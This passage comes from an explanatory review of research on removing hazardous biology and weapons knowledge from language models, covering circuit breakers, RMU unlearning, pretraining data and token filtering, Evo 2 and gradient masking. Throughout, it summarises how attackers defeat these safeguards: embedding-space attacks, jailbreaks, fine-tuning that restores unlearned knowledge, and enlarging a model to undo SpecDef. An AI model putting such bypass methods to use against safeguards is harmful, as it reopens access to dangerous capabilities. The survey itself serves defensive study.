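where $h_0$ is again the original model's activation vector and $h$ the new one. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal). Once the vectors are orthogonal the penalty is zero, so training has no reason to push them further apart. There is no target size to tune, which Zou and colleagues found troublesome with RMU's approach. A second penalty, as in RMU, holds activations on harmless text in place. Training begins with all the weight on disruption and ends with the two penalties weighted equally.

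A model with refusal training rarely enters the harmful state when given a harmful request, so the team trained on harmful answers with the requests removed. They also added examples of proper refusals to the retain set so that the model would keep its ability to refuse.

Circuit breaking cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average compliance with harmful requests on HarmBench from 38.1% to 3.8%, while its score on a test of conversation quality fell only from 8.05 to 8.00. For Mistral-7B, another open-weight model, compliance fell from 76.7% to 9.8%. An alternative that trains the model against a specific attack reduced Mistral's compliance only to 31.7% and lowered its conversation score from 7.60 to 6.00.

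*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) soon showed that these figures were too optimistic for at least one kind of attack. Zou and colleagues had measured success rates of 9.6% and 15.7% for attacks on the numbers that represent the input words inside the model, but after a few simple changes, Schwinn's attacks succeeded 100% of the time. Such attacks require access to the model's internals, so the result matters more for downloaded models than for chat services. It still shows how much a low success rate can depend on the tester's persistence.

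### Removed or hidden?

Li and colleagues suspected that RMU, which changes only three layers, might hide knowledge rather than remove it. Deeb and Roger (2024) later tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*

They first needed to define removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has completely unlearned this date, its weights should have come out the same had the correct answer been 1949, apart from random variation in training. In symbols,

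$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0,$$

where $Y$ is the correct answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The mutual information $I$ measures how much the unlearned weights reveal about the answer.

This quantity is impractical to compute for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it indirectly. They collected facts that are hard to guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and had the model unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. If the retrained model can recall those held-out facts, they must still have been in the weights, because the retraining didn't include them.

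The team retrained Llama 3 8B on 628 facts and tested it on 157, using historical dates, general knowledge and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They compared three unlearning methods, including RMU, each at a strength that lowered the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. In every case the unlearned model recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining.

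That ratio exaggerates the recovery somewhat, because guessing among four options already gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 60%, for example, a model that had forgotten everything would still appear to recover 42%. But 88% is well above that. Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened the RMU unlearning of the historical dates until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the dates.

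The result was different for invented birthdays that the model had learned through fine-tuning. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. Recently learned facts may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining, so testing a method on newly taught facts can make it look better than it is. The test is also more informative when it recovers the facts than when it doesn't, since a method could hide each fact separately and leave retraining with no common pattern to undo.

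Deeb and Roger's result is two years old, but newer measurements give little reason to think the problem has gone away. Rosati and colleagues retrained models protected by a range of methods and counted the steps each one took to score above 60% on hazardous biology. The table shows results for some of these methods on Llama-3.1-8B, retrained with the largest weight updates the team tried.

| Protection | Score before retraining | Average steps to pass 60% |
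|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 10 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 23 |
| Circuit breaking | 25.1% | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 33 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 66 |

RMU and circuit breaking added only 13 steps to the ten that the unprotected model needed, while a separate model trained on filtered data took 126. These counts measure tamper resistance, but they are weaker evidence that the knowledge was still there. The unprotected model started at 48.2%, so the retraining must have taught it something new as well as uncovering what it knew. Deeb and Roger's design is better at separating new learning from recovered knowledge.

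### Making the weights resist retraining

RepNoise and TAR did better than RMU in that comparison because they were designed to make harmful retraining difficult. RepNoise adds noise to the model's internal representations of harmful material. But when Deeb and Roger retrained a RepNoise model with a wide range of settings, it reached the same accuracy as the original model did after fine-tuning.

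The results of these tests depend heavily on the settings. With the smallest updates that Rosati and colleagues tried, the TAR model had reached only 30.7% after 510 steps, so anyone who tested only that setting would have concluded that TAR worked.

Rosati and colleagues then asked what determines the number of steps in the first place. Training reduces a model's error by moving its weights downhill on an error surface. In the most favourable case they consider, with a smooth, bowl-shaped surface and the best possible training method of its type, the number of steps $N$ needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest error satisfies

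$$N \ge \sqrt{\frac{2L\,d^2}{\varepsilon}} - 1 .$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the current weights to the best ones, and $L$ measures how sharply the surface can curve. On a sharply curved surface a large step overshoots, so training has to take more, smaller steps. Making $L$ a hundred times larger makes $N$ about ten times larger.

A defender could therefore try to increase the distance or the curvature, or look for a hollow in the surface where training gets stuck. The paper argues that suitable hollows are rare and hard to find, and that a pretrained model usually starts close to whatever an attacker wants to teach it. The remaining option is to increase the curvature.

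Rosati and colleagues' method, SpecDef, multiplies the strongest effects of a few weight matrices by a large factor and inserts extra layers that cancel the change. The model gives practically the same answers as before. Even with a factor of a billion, its scores on standard tests moved by no more than about one percentage point. But ordinary retraining overshoots so badly that it wrecks the model. With a factor of 10,000, every attempt to restore the hazardous biology knowledge broke the model, usually after about ten steps. Rosati and colleagues count this as a success, since an attacker has no use for a broken model.

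However, SpecDef blocks harmless retraining just as effectively. A hospital adapting the model to its own records would run into the same problem, and such adaptation is one of the main reasons to download an open-weight model. The team hopes later versions can restrict the effect to particular subjects.

### What the 2026 limit proves

The same paper then proves that someone who understands the defence can undo it. If the defender has multiplied the strongest effects by $M$, an attacker who makes the model $m$ times larger can bring this down to

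$$M^{1/m}.$$

A millionfold defence falls to a thousandfold if the attacker doubles the model's size, and to a hundredfold if they triple it. The defender can choose a larger $M$, but squaring $M$ only doubles the model size the attacker needs.

Rosati and colleagues tried this on the small model from their refusal experiment, with every layer protected by a factor of ten million. Restoring normal training took about ten times as many parameters (individual weights). Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. This would discourage a casual user but is still within reach of someone with a good gaming computer. The extra memory and time would be greater for a much larger model.

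The proof assumes that the training data has a bounded size and that the parts of the network other than its weight matrices can't amplify changes without limit. The paper argues that common designs meet these conditions. If they hold, the weight matrices are the only place where a defender can raise the curvature as far as they like without changing what the model does. The broader claim, that any method of slowing harmful training is open to this attack, also depends on ruling out the other two options. The paper rules them out by citing earlier results and failed attempts, so one of them might still work.

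The theorem covers only defences that work by slowing training. As alternatives, Rosati and colleagues suggest hardware that verifies what is running on it, and forms of encryption that let people use a model without being able to alter it freely. They also think slowing methods are worth having where there is no attacker, for example to stop a well-meaning customer from accidentally removing the safeguards while fine-tuning. Their analysis leaves out people who can afford to train a model from scratch or to distil one (train a new model on the old one's outputs), and these people wouldn't need to overcome the defence.

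### What a model can still work out

Even if someone invented an unlearning method that passed all these tests, the model might still be able to infer what it had lost. If the developer erases one step of a laboratory procedure but leaves the steps before and after it, a model with a good grasp of biochemistry may be able to work out the missing step.

Deeb and Roger's definition excludes this possibility because it covers only facts that are practically impossible to guess. They also note that their test doesn't work for skills such as programming, which don't break down into independent facts. So the best available test of removal covers isolated facts, but developers are often more worried about capabilities that draw on many related facts.

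Li and colleagues expected that removing yellow material from a model would also prevent it from inferring red material. Their results on a private set of biology questions gave this some support, but the expectation is less likely to hold as models improve. A model that reasons well needs fewer stored facts to reach the same conclusion, and if it has web access it can look up some of the missing ones.

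The developer can respond by adding more related knowledge to the forget set, but this makes the model less useful to legitimate users. This is a particular problem in cybersecurity, where defenders need to understand attacks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning such knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers.

### Unlearning inside a closed model

Most of the evidence against unlearning comes from people who could retrain the model. Users of a closed model can't alter its weights directly, but some providers let customers fine-tune a version through the API. A customer could use fine-tuning to teach the model hazardous material. Li and colleagues propose that the provider apply unlearning after the customer's training and before the model goes into service. Filtering the original training data wouldn't help against material the customer added later.

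For a closed model, the more relevant test is whether unlearning withstands jailbreaks. Li and colleagues tried an automated attack on Yi-34B with one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The original model gave the answers in under 50 rounds, while the RMU version still produced gibberish after 2,500. But the test used only two questions, and Deeb and Roger cite later work in which people broke through RMU with attacks written by hand.

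Deeb and Roger also concede that safety may not require complete removal, since making the knowledge hard enough to reach could be sufficient. They prefer the stricter standard because jailbreak resistance is so difficult to measure. Testers can't try every attack, and they tend to overestimate a defence that has survived the attacks they tried.

This seems a reasonable case for using unlearning together with filters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of attacks get past a provider's classifiers and that an unlearned model gives a usable answer to 20% of attacks. If the two defences fail independently, only 0.2% of attacks succeed. In practice the same attacker may be good at defeating both, so the figure would probably be between 0.2% and 1%. The provider would have to weigh that gain against the virology knowledge that ordinary users would lose, unless it keeps an unrestricted version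 for approved users. If someone steals the weights, the filters no longer apply, and a few dozen steps of further training may undo the unlearning.

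## What happens when dangerous material is left out of the training data?

Retraining tends to undo unlearning because the knowledge is often still in the weights. If the developer removes dangerous material before pretraining, there should be much less to recover, and anyone who wants the capability has to teach it to the model. But the developer has to sort hundreds of millions of documents in advance, and mistakes are expensive to correct.

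### Filtering whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch, some with and some without documents on the biology relevant to biological weapons. They defined this subject using WMDP's biology forget set, a collection of 24,453 research papers.

To build a first filter that takes little compute, they had a language model read 15,231 of these papers and list scientific terms that are unlikely to appear in general text. They then dropped terms that are also common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178. The filter flags any document containing two or more of these terms. In a test set that included web pages, it caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. False positives are to be expected, since the list includes terms such as "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics".

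In the full pipeline, a small classifier then checks each suspicious document and returns the harmless ones to the training data. The team trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents. Most of the expert-labelled examples were research papers, so the team had a model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the subject in those forms.

The paper's "strong" filter discards every document the list flags, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The "weak" filter does the same for most of the training but uses the classifier in a final phase on higher-quality text, where it removes 4.96% of documents, compared with 9.36% for the strong filter.

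Every model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of them in that final phase. The filtered models were trained on a little of their text twice to reach that total. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training, even when the classifier checked suspicious documents in both phases, because the keyword list clears more than 90% of documents with almost no computation.

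The team also found that many of WMDP's biology questions can be guessed. Always picking the longest answer gives 46% accuracy. Three other models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly without seeing the question text, so the team removed those, leaving 868. In a second version of the test, the model is given each of the four options separately, and the one it rates most likely counts as its answer.

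The scores below are percentages. Random guessing scores about 25% on the first three tests. Another table in the paper lists the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score as 51.9, which would make the weak filter's apparent gain on that test much smaller. The other scores differ between tables by less than one point.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice without the guessable questions | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
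| Hazardous biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| Predicting a passage's last word (LAMBADA) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| Everyday common sense (HellaSwag) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

When the testers scored each answer separately, the filtered models did little or no better than guessing. On the multiple-choice version they scored nine or ten points above guessing, so filtering removed only about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance. To check whether the filtered models scored lower just because they had less exposure to exams, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models further on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both scores rose by only about two points, which suggests that the filtered model has less knowledge.

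General abilities hardly changed, although the strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. But the team's separate test of harmless biology covers only high-school and college biology, leaving out virology and medical genetics because they overlap so much with WMDP. That makes sense for checking for unintended damage, but it means the test doesn't measure how much less helpful the filtered model would be to a student revising virology.

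### How long the ignorance lasts

To measure tamper resistance, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on the papers they had used to define the hazardous subject. Some of these papers were the sources for WMDP's questions, so an attacker would struggle to find more relevant material. The retraining covered about 300 million tokens in 10,000 steps and took 17 hours on two graphics processors.

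The filtered models resisted for the whole run, more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking (the method from the previous section that disrupts a model's internal states). Even without an attacker, retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, but it left the filtered models' hazardous biology scores unchanged. This matters for a hospital or company that wants to adapt a downloaded model without accidentally removing its safeguards.

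The number of steps it takes to retrain a filtered model depends heavily on the retraining settings. This may explain the gap between the 10,000 steps and the 126 that Rosati and colleagues needed, and it means neither number applies to filtered models in general. O'Brien and colleagues expect other attacks to recover more than theirs did.

They also point out that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more. They think finding good training material would be harder, and they cite WMDP's cost of over $200,000 as a rough guide. That figure calls for some caution because the papers in the forget set came from PubMed, a public database.

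The $200,000 also paid for writing the test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need. Choosing the right papers still takes expertise, and dangerous instructions should be harder to collect than WMDP's milder material. O'Brien and colleagues leave open how much the effort of collecting such material affects an attack's success.

The researchers also tried teaching the models false information. They had another model rewrite the WMDP papers in two versions, one with subtle errors and one with blatant errors, and mixed both into the data for the final phase of training. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology. The researchers suspect that the false papers still made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them guess.

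### Filtering single tokens

A document filter keeps or discards each text as a whole. Rathi and Radford found that only about 23% of the documents in their training data contained no medical tokens, and many contained just a few. Their document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but about half of the tokens in those documents weren't medical. A document filter therefore discards a lot of harmless text while letting through short medical passages in documents on other subjects.

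A model can learn from short passages scattered through documents on other subjects. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some basic French from phrases in English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their definition of medicine includes virology and immunology but not epidemiology or public health, so it is unclear whether a question about how a virus spreads would count as medicine.

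To label the tokens, they used an existing tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features. They picked out about 600 features that respond to medical content. A token counts as medical if it strongly activates at least two of them. The label then spreads to neighbouring tokens that activate at least one, so that it covers a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" instead of only the last word. This method was too slow for the full training data, so they trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, since "virus" could mean a pathogen or a malicious computer program.

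Rathi and Radford compared two ways of using these labels. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but learns nothing from trying to predict them. A language model normally trains by predicting each token $x_t$ from the tokens before it, $x_{<t}$. With masking, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $m_t$ is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others. This keeps the surrounding sentence intact, but the model may still learn something about a medical word by using it to predict the harmless words that follow. In removal, the developer also replaces each medical token with a blank placeholder. The model then never sees the word, but it has to learn from sentences with holes in them.

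The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens harmed biology ability less than filtering whole documents. The largest filtered models scored close to guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. They lost slight ability in biology and showed no noticeable loss in subjects further from medicine.

When asked medical questions in ordinary language, the models trained with token filtering were at least ten times less likely to answer correctly than the unfiltered model. Their responses rarely indicated a lack of knowledge. One model's answer attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying, peer pressure and social media. A user might spot that mistake, but other mistakes were more plausible, so a developer would probably want to train a filtered model to decline such questions.

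### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford's most striking result is a "compute slowdown" of more than 7,000 for their largest model with token removal, compared with about 30 for document filtering. To calculate it, they take the filtered model's error in predicting medical text and estimate how much computing an unfiltered model would need to reach the same error. If $C_f$ is the computing spent on the filtered model and $C_b$ the smaller amount that the unfiltered one would need, the slowdown is

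$$S = \frac{C_f}{C_b}.$$

If training the filtered model takes 7,000 hours, an unfiltered model would predict medical text equally well after about one hour on the same machines. With document filtering instead, the unfiltered model would need about 233 hours to match the filtered one.

The slowdown grew with model size because extra computing improved the filtered models' medical predictions more slowly than the unfiltered models'. This is encouraging for developers of large models, but the exact figure is less certain than it sounds. In this kind of training, computing grows roughly with the square of model size, so the largest model used about 900 times as much as the smallest. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore seems to depend on extending the unfiltered curve below the smallest model the team trained.

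Separately from the slowdown, Rathi and Radford measured how hard the restriction is to undo, by retraining the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model. Document filtering required 1.5 times as many tokens as a model that had undergone RMU (the unlearning method from the previous section), loss masking 3 times and removal 13 times. Removal was clearly the hardest to undo, but a factor of 13 is far smaller than the 7,000-fold slowdown.

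Starting the filter 40% of the way through pretraining made it about ten times less effective, so a developer can't save much effort by filtering only the last part of the data. This also suggests that a developer could add the missing material back later without restarting training, for instance to make an unrestricted version for approved users.

It is unclear how far the trend continues. O'Brien and colleagues' models had 6.9 billion parameters and no chat training, and they scored well below other open models of similar size. Rathi and Radford, whose models were smaller still, warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, which would make filtering less effective for large models. Their experiments can't rule this out.

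### Narrow and broad filters

Anthropic has tested filtering out material on CBRN weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes pairs of models trained from scratch, one on ordinary data and one on data without the documents that a classifier had scored as harmful. Both models in a pair were trained on the same number of examples, so a difference in their scores shouldn't come from the amount of training data.

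The team tried six kinds of classifier, from a simple count of dangerous names to a large language model with written instructions. The large model was the most accurate on artificial test documents, but running it on all the training data would have cost too much. The team therefore used a much smaller model, of the same type as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which they had fine-tuned on labelled examples.

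They also had the large model double-check the small model's work. Surprisingly, this combination slightly increased harmful knowledge. Chen and colleagues suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones. If so, a developer can't choose a filter by its test accuracy alone and has to train models on the filtered data to find out whether the filter works.

With the best filter, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the team describes this as a 33% reduction:

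$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}\approx 0.33.$$

Scores on general knowledge, prose and computer code showed no significant drop. Mathematics scores were noisier across filter settings. The harmful score fell by far more than its stated margin of 0.4 points, so the effect is probably real, but it is small. The unfiltered model's harmful score was already low, which left little room for a reduction. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning could restore what the model had lost.

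Filtering did much more in Rathi and Radford's experiment, where medical exam scores fell almost to the level of guessing. One likely reason is that removing all of medicine also removes most of what a model would need to work out a missing medical fact. A narrower filter for weapons material leaves general chemistry and biology in place, and a capable model may be able to infer some of the missing details from them.

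A broader filter harms legitimate users more, as a larger forget set does in unlearning. In Anthropic's tests, an overly aggressive filter mainly weakened the model's chemistry and biology, which a vaccine researcher needs. O'Brien and colleagues reduced the problem by replacing some discarded documents with ones that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had passed, to keep a similar amount of science in the training data. This helps with general biology, but it can't preserve knowledge that is useful to the researcher and the attacker for the same reasons.

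Rathi and Radford also note that their classifier identifies text about medicine, whereas a developer wants to remove any text that makes the model better at the dangerous task. Some of that text may not mention the subject. In later work, described in the next section, researchers try to rely less on accurate labels by controlling where in the network the model stores what it learns.

### When someone supplies the missing information

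A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing information if a user pastes a scientific paper containing it into the prompt or the model finds one through a web search.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a different biology paper. In the closed-book version, the model saw only the question. In the open-book version, it also saw the abstract, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book version, so the filter had removed knowledge of the subject but not the ability to understand a text about it.

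Training filtered models further with circuit breaking made them less likely to answer correctly, even with the abstract in the prompt. The combination also held up better than filtering alone when testers gave the model 16 sample questions with answers or interfered with its internal activations. Filtering is harder to undo by retraining, and circuit breaking makes supplied information harder to use, so each method makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. But no combination withstood fine-tuning followed by an open-book test. Someone with the weights can first weaken the circuit breaking and then supply the facts that filtering removed.

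O'Brien and colleagues add that a model with a search tool may give an attacker little extra help, because the attacker could do the same search. This argument is fairly convincing for a single fact on a public web page, but less so for a task that involves finding, comparing and applying information from many technical papers, because the attacker may lack the training to do that. An open-book multiple-choice test measures only the simpler task of looking up a fact.

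Data filtering may add little to a closed model whose filters on prompts and answers work well. The provider needs those filters anyway to catch dangerous information supplied to the model, and they could also stop the model from answering from memory. This argument is weaker if attackers can sometimes get past the filters, and it doesn't apply to open weights, where anyone can leave the filters out.

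Rathi and Radford suggest another benefit for closed models. A model that lacks the knowledge would have to reason about the subject at length before answering, giving a classifier more text to check. Whether this helps depends on how well the classifier recognises dangerous reasoning, which they didn't test.

A provider can also make use of the weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users access to a database of the missing material, which the filtered model could consult only for them. The vaccine researcher would then get useful answers, and the provider wouldn't have to train a second model.

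### Does filtering make refusal harder to teach?

Earlier research on toxic language gives a reason to doubt that leaving harmful material out of the training data makes a model safer. Rathi and Radford summarise two studies, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) and *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Kenneth Li and colleagues, 2025), as finding that reducing the amount of toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity and harder to train to respond to it properly.

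Rathi and Radford expected a similar result with medicine. They trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse common medical questions while continuing to answer ordinary requests, then tested the models on new requests of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered model.

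O'Brien and colleagues propose an explanation for the conflict. They distinguish knowledge, such as a precise scientific fact, from a propensity, such as a tendency to be insulting or to go along with harmful requests. A model can put together an insult from ordinary words and common patterns of speech, even if toxic text was removed from its training data. But if it has never read the exact conditions for a laboratory procedure, it can't provide them unless it can infer them from related facts.

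O'Brien and colleagues tested part of this idea on two chat models from another team, each with 1.7 billion parameters. One had been trained on ordinary data and the other on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They tried to get both models to comply with harmful requests, either by fine-tuning them or by including examples of compliance in the prompt. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the other, and it was considerably more vulnerable to the examples. Circuit breaking protected both models well.

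This fits the explanation, but it shows only that filtering did little to prevent a harmful propensity in one pair of small models. The test didn't examine whether removing knowledge makes refusals easier to teach, and the team couldn't have tested this on its biology models because they had no chat training.

Rathi and Radford's more specific explanation is that a model trained without medical text only has to separate familiar from unfamiliar material to refuse medical questions. Toxic text is different because most of its words also appear in harmless text, so the model has to understand how the words are being used. In support of this, they found that filtered models could distinguish medical from non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered model, but were much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, where familiarity was no help because both subjects were unfamiliar.

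The results for document filtering suggest that the distinction between knowledge and propensity is only part of the explanation. That model had also lost medical knowledge, but after refusal training it turned down ordinary requests almost as often as medical questions. If removing knowledge were enough to make refusal easier to learn, document filtering should have helped too. A cleaner boundary between what the model has and hasn't seen seems to matter as well. Document filtering blurs this boundary because it leaves medical phrases in some of the documents it keeps and discards ordinary language in the ones it removes.

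The studies don't really contradict each other, but the favourable result applies only to one subject, one size of model and plain questions, with no one trying to break the refusals. It also concerns refusing a whole subject. A developer who wanted a model to discuss vaccines but refuse questions about making viruses more dangerous might find that harder after filtering out virology, because the model would know too little to tell the two apart.

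### Evo 2 and missing viruses

Developers have also filtered the training data of models that work with DNA instead of ordinary language. Evo 2, developed by the Arc Institute and its partners, learns to predict genetic sequences and can generate new ones. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025) explain in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept viruses that infect bacteria.

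This kind of filtering is simpler than sorting web pages, because genetic databases already record which organism a sequence comes from. The developers found that Evo 2 predicted the excluded viruses' sequences poorly and couldn't usefully predict how mutations would affect proteins from viruses that infect humans. That makes it less useful to an attacker, but also to researchers who want to anticipate how a virus might evolve or design a vaccine against it.

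Later work suggests that fine-tuning can partly undo the restriction. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting related sequences it wasn't trained on. It also gained some ability to identify variants of the Covid-19 virus that evade immunity, even though the fine-tuning data didn't include that virus. It scored only about 0.6 on that task, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

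In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues hoped that the difficulty of collecting suitable data would slow an attacker down. This obstacle is much smaller for a DNA model, because much of the excluded material is already in public databases, sorted by species. Filtering can keep such a model from having the capability at release, but how long that lasts depends partly on who else can get the data.

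## Can a capability be trained into a removable part of the model?

Data filtering removes only the documents the filter finds, and a filter that spares more harmless text will usually miss more dangerous text. The missed documents may matter more as models grow. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites research on deliberately corrupted training data, in which the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models and datasets got larger. If the same is true of documents containing dangerous knowledge, larger models need more accurate filters.

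Some researchers therefore keep the dangerous documents in the training data and control where in the network the model stores what it learns from them. The developer can then delete that part of the network.

### Choosing where the model learns

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the general method. In ordinary training, an algorithm calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's prediction error. These numbers make up the gradient, which is used to adjust all the weights slightly. Gradient routing sets parts of the gradient to zero (or scales them) depending on the text, so that a dangerous document changes only the weights the developer has chosen.

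Shilov and colleagues' December 2025 version is called selective gradient masking. Before training, they reserve a few units in every layer for the dangerous subject. The weights in these units are the removable part, and the rest of the network is the permanent part. Suppose the training data includes a paper on how to make a virus spread more easily, which a classifier has labelled dangerous, a bread recipe it has labelled safe, and a web page it has left unlabelled because it was unsure.

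| Document | Weights used to predict the text | Updates the removable part? | Updates the permanent part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus paper (labelled dangerous) | All | Yes | No, because the developer sets this part of the gradient to zero |
| Bread recipe (labelled safe) | Permanent part only | No | Yes |
| Web page (unlabelled) | All | Yes | Yes |

Switching off the removable part during training on the recipe trains the permanent part to work alone. The permanent part needs to do this because the developer sets every removable weight to zero at the end of training.

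Cloud and colleagues' original version blocks the gradient while the algorithm is still passing it back through the network. This also distorts the updates to weights that are supposed to learn and lets some dangerous material into the permanent part. Shilov and colleagues calculate the whole gradient first, then discard the parts they don't want.

### Why unlabelled documents tend to settle there

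Suppose the unlabelled web page covers the same virology as the paper. Training on it could update either part, but Cloud and colleagues expect most of the learning to go into the removable part, an effect they call absorption. The removable part has already learned from labelled papers to recognise patterns that help predict virology text. These patterns make the model's errors on the web page smaller, so the permanent part has less left to learn.

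In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues sent the updates for the word "California" to a single number in the model's activations. That number also came to represent related words they hadn't routed, such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". Absorption didn't occur in DEMix, an older design that uses either the general part or the specialised part for a given text, never both. This fits the explanation, since a specialised part that is switched off can't help predict an unlabelled document.

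The team also tried the method on a 0.7-billion-parameter model, routing just 20 virology-related tokens. Deleting the removable part at first hurt the model's predictions on ordinary text even more than on hazardous biology, so they repaired the model with a little fine-tuning. They then retrained it on two hazardous papers, which is a very weak attempt to restore the deleted knowledge. Afterwards, its prediction error was still 0.182 higher than before deletion on hazardous biology and 0.032 higher on ordinary text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation hardly changed the result, so the model had lost more than those words.

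### Removing Spanish

Shilov and colleagues first tested their method by trying to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 other hidden units for Spanish. They deliberately left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled.

To measure how much Spanish got into the permanent part, they calculated how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to read to predict Spanish equally well:

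$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in the training data}}.$$

When 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the removable part was deleted, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is a leakage of about 0.7%. For data filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed below 2% even with 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models.

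The researchers also checked which weights an unlabelled story would change. Spanish stories mainly changed the removable part, as absorption predicts. But they changed the permanent part only slightly less than English stories did, so the size of the updates can't fully explain the low leakage. The researchers suspect that the direction of the updates matters too.

The method made the model somewhat worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its English was about as good as the filtered model's had been 80% of the way through training.

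This was also a fairly easy test. The team chose the unlabelled stories at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss unusual documents, which may also be harder to absorb. Spanish is also much easier to distinguish from English than dangerous virology is from ordinary biology.

### Removing biology

The second experiment used more realistic labels. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Wikipedia's own classifier gave each article a single topic, so articles with other labels could still contain biology.

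They compared gradient masking with a weak filter, which discards biology articles, and a strict filter, which also discards medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows each method's "compute penalty". A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model could do equally well with 38% less computing. The aim is a high penalty on biology and a low one elsewhere.

| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | Gradient masking |
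|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The filtered models have negative penalties on general knowledge because the training time saved on biology went to other subjects. The paper gives the penalty for gradient masking as 5% in some places and 6% in others. With either figure, it is about 15 percentage points higher than the weak filter's penalty.

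Gradient masking removed the most biology and kept more of the neighbouring sciences than the strict filter did. But the weak filter removed nearly as much biology and did much less damage to those sciences. A developer would therefore need to care a great deal about removing the last few percentage points of biology to choose gradient masking. Shilov and colleagues argue that these points could matter in advanced models, which can learn from very few examples. Their models were too small for a test like WMDP, so they measured only how well each model predicted text.

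Shilov and colleagues also retrained the models on biology until they matched the unfiltered model. This took 92 million biology tokens after gradient masking or strict filtering, 85 million after weak filtering and 13 million after RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations. Gradient masking is therefore much harder to undo than RMU, but about as hard as filtering. Its advantage over filtering is that it copes better with labelling errors. Shilov and colleagues expect it, like filtering, to be weak against someone supplying the missing information in the prompt.

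### Training a fresh model to imitate an unlearned one

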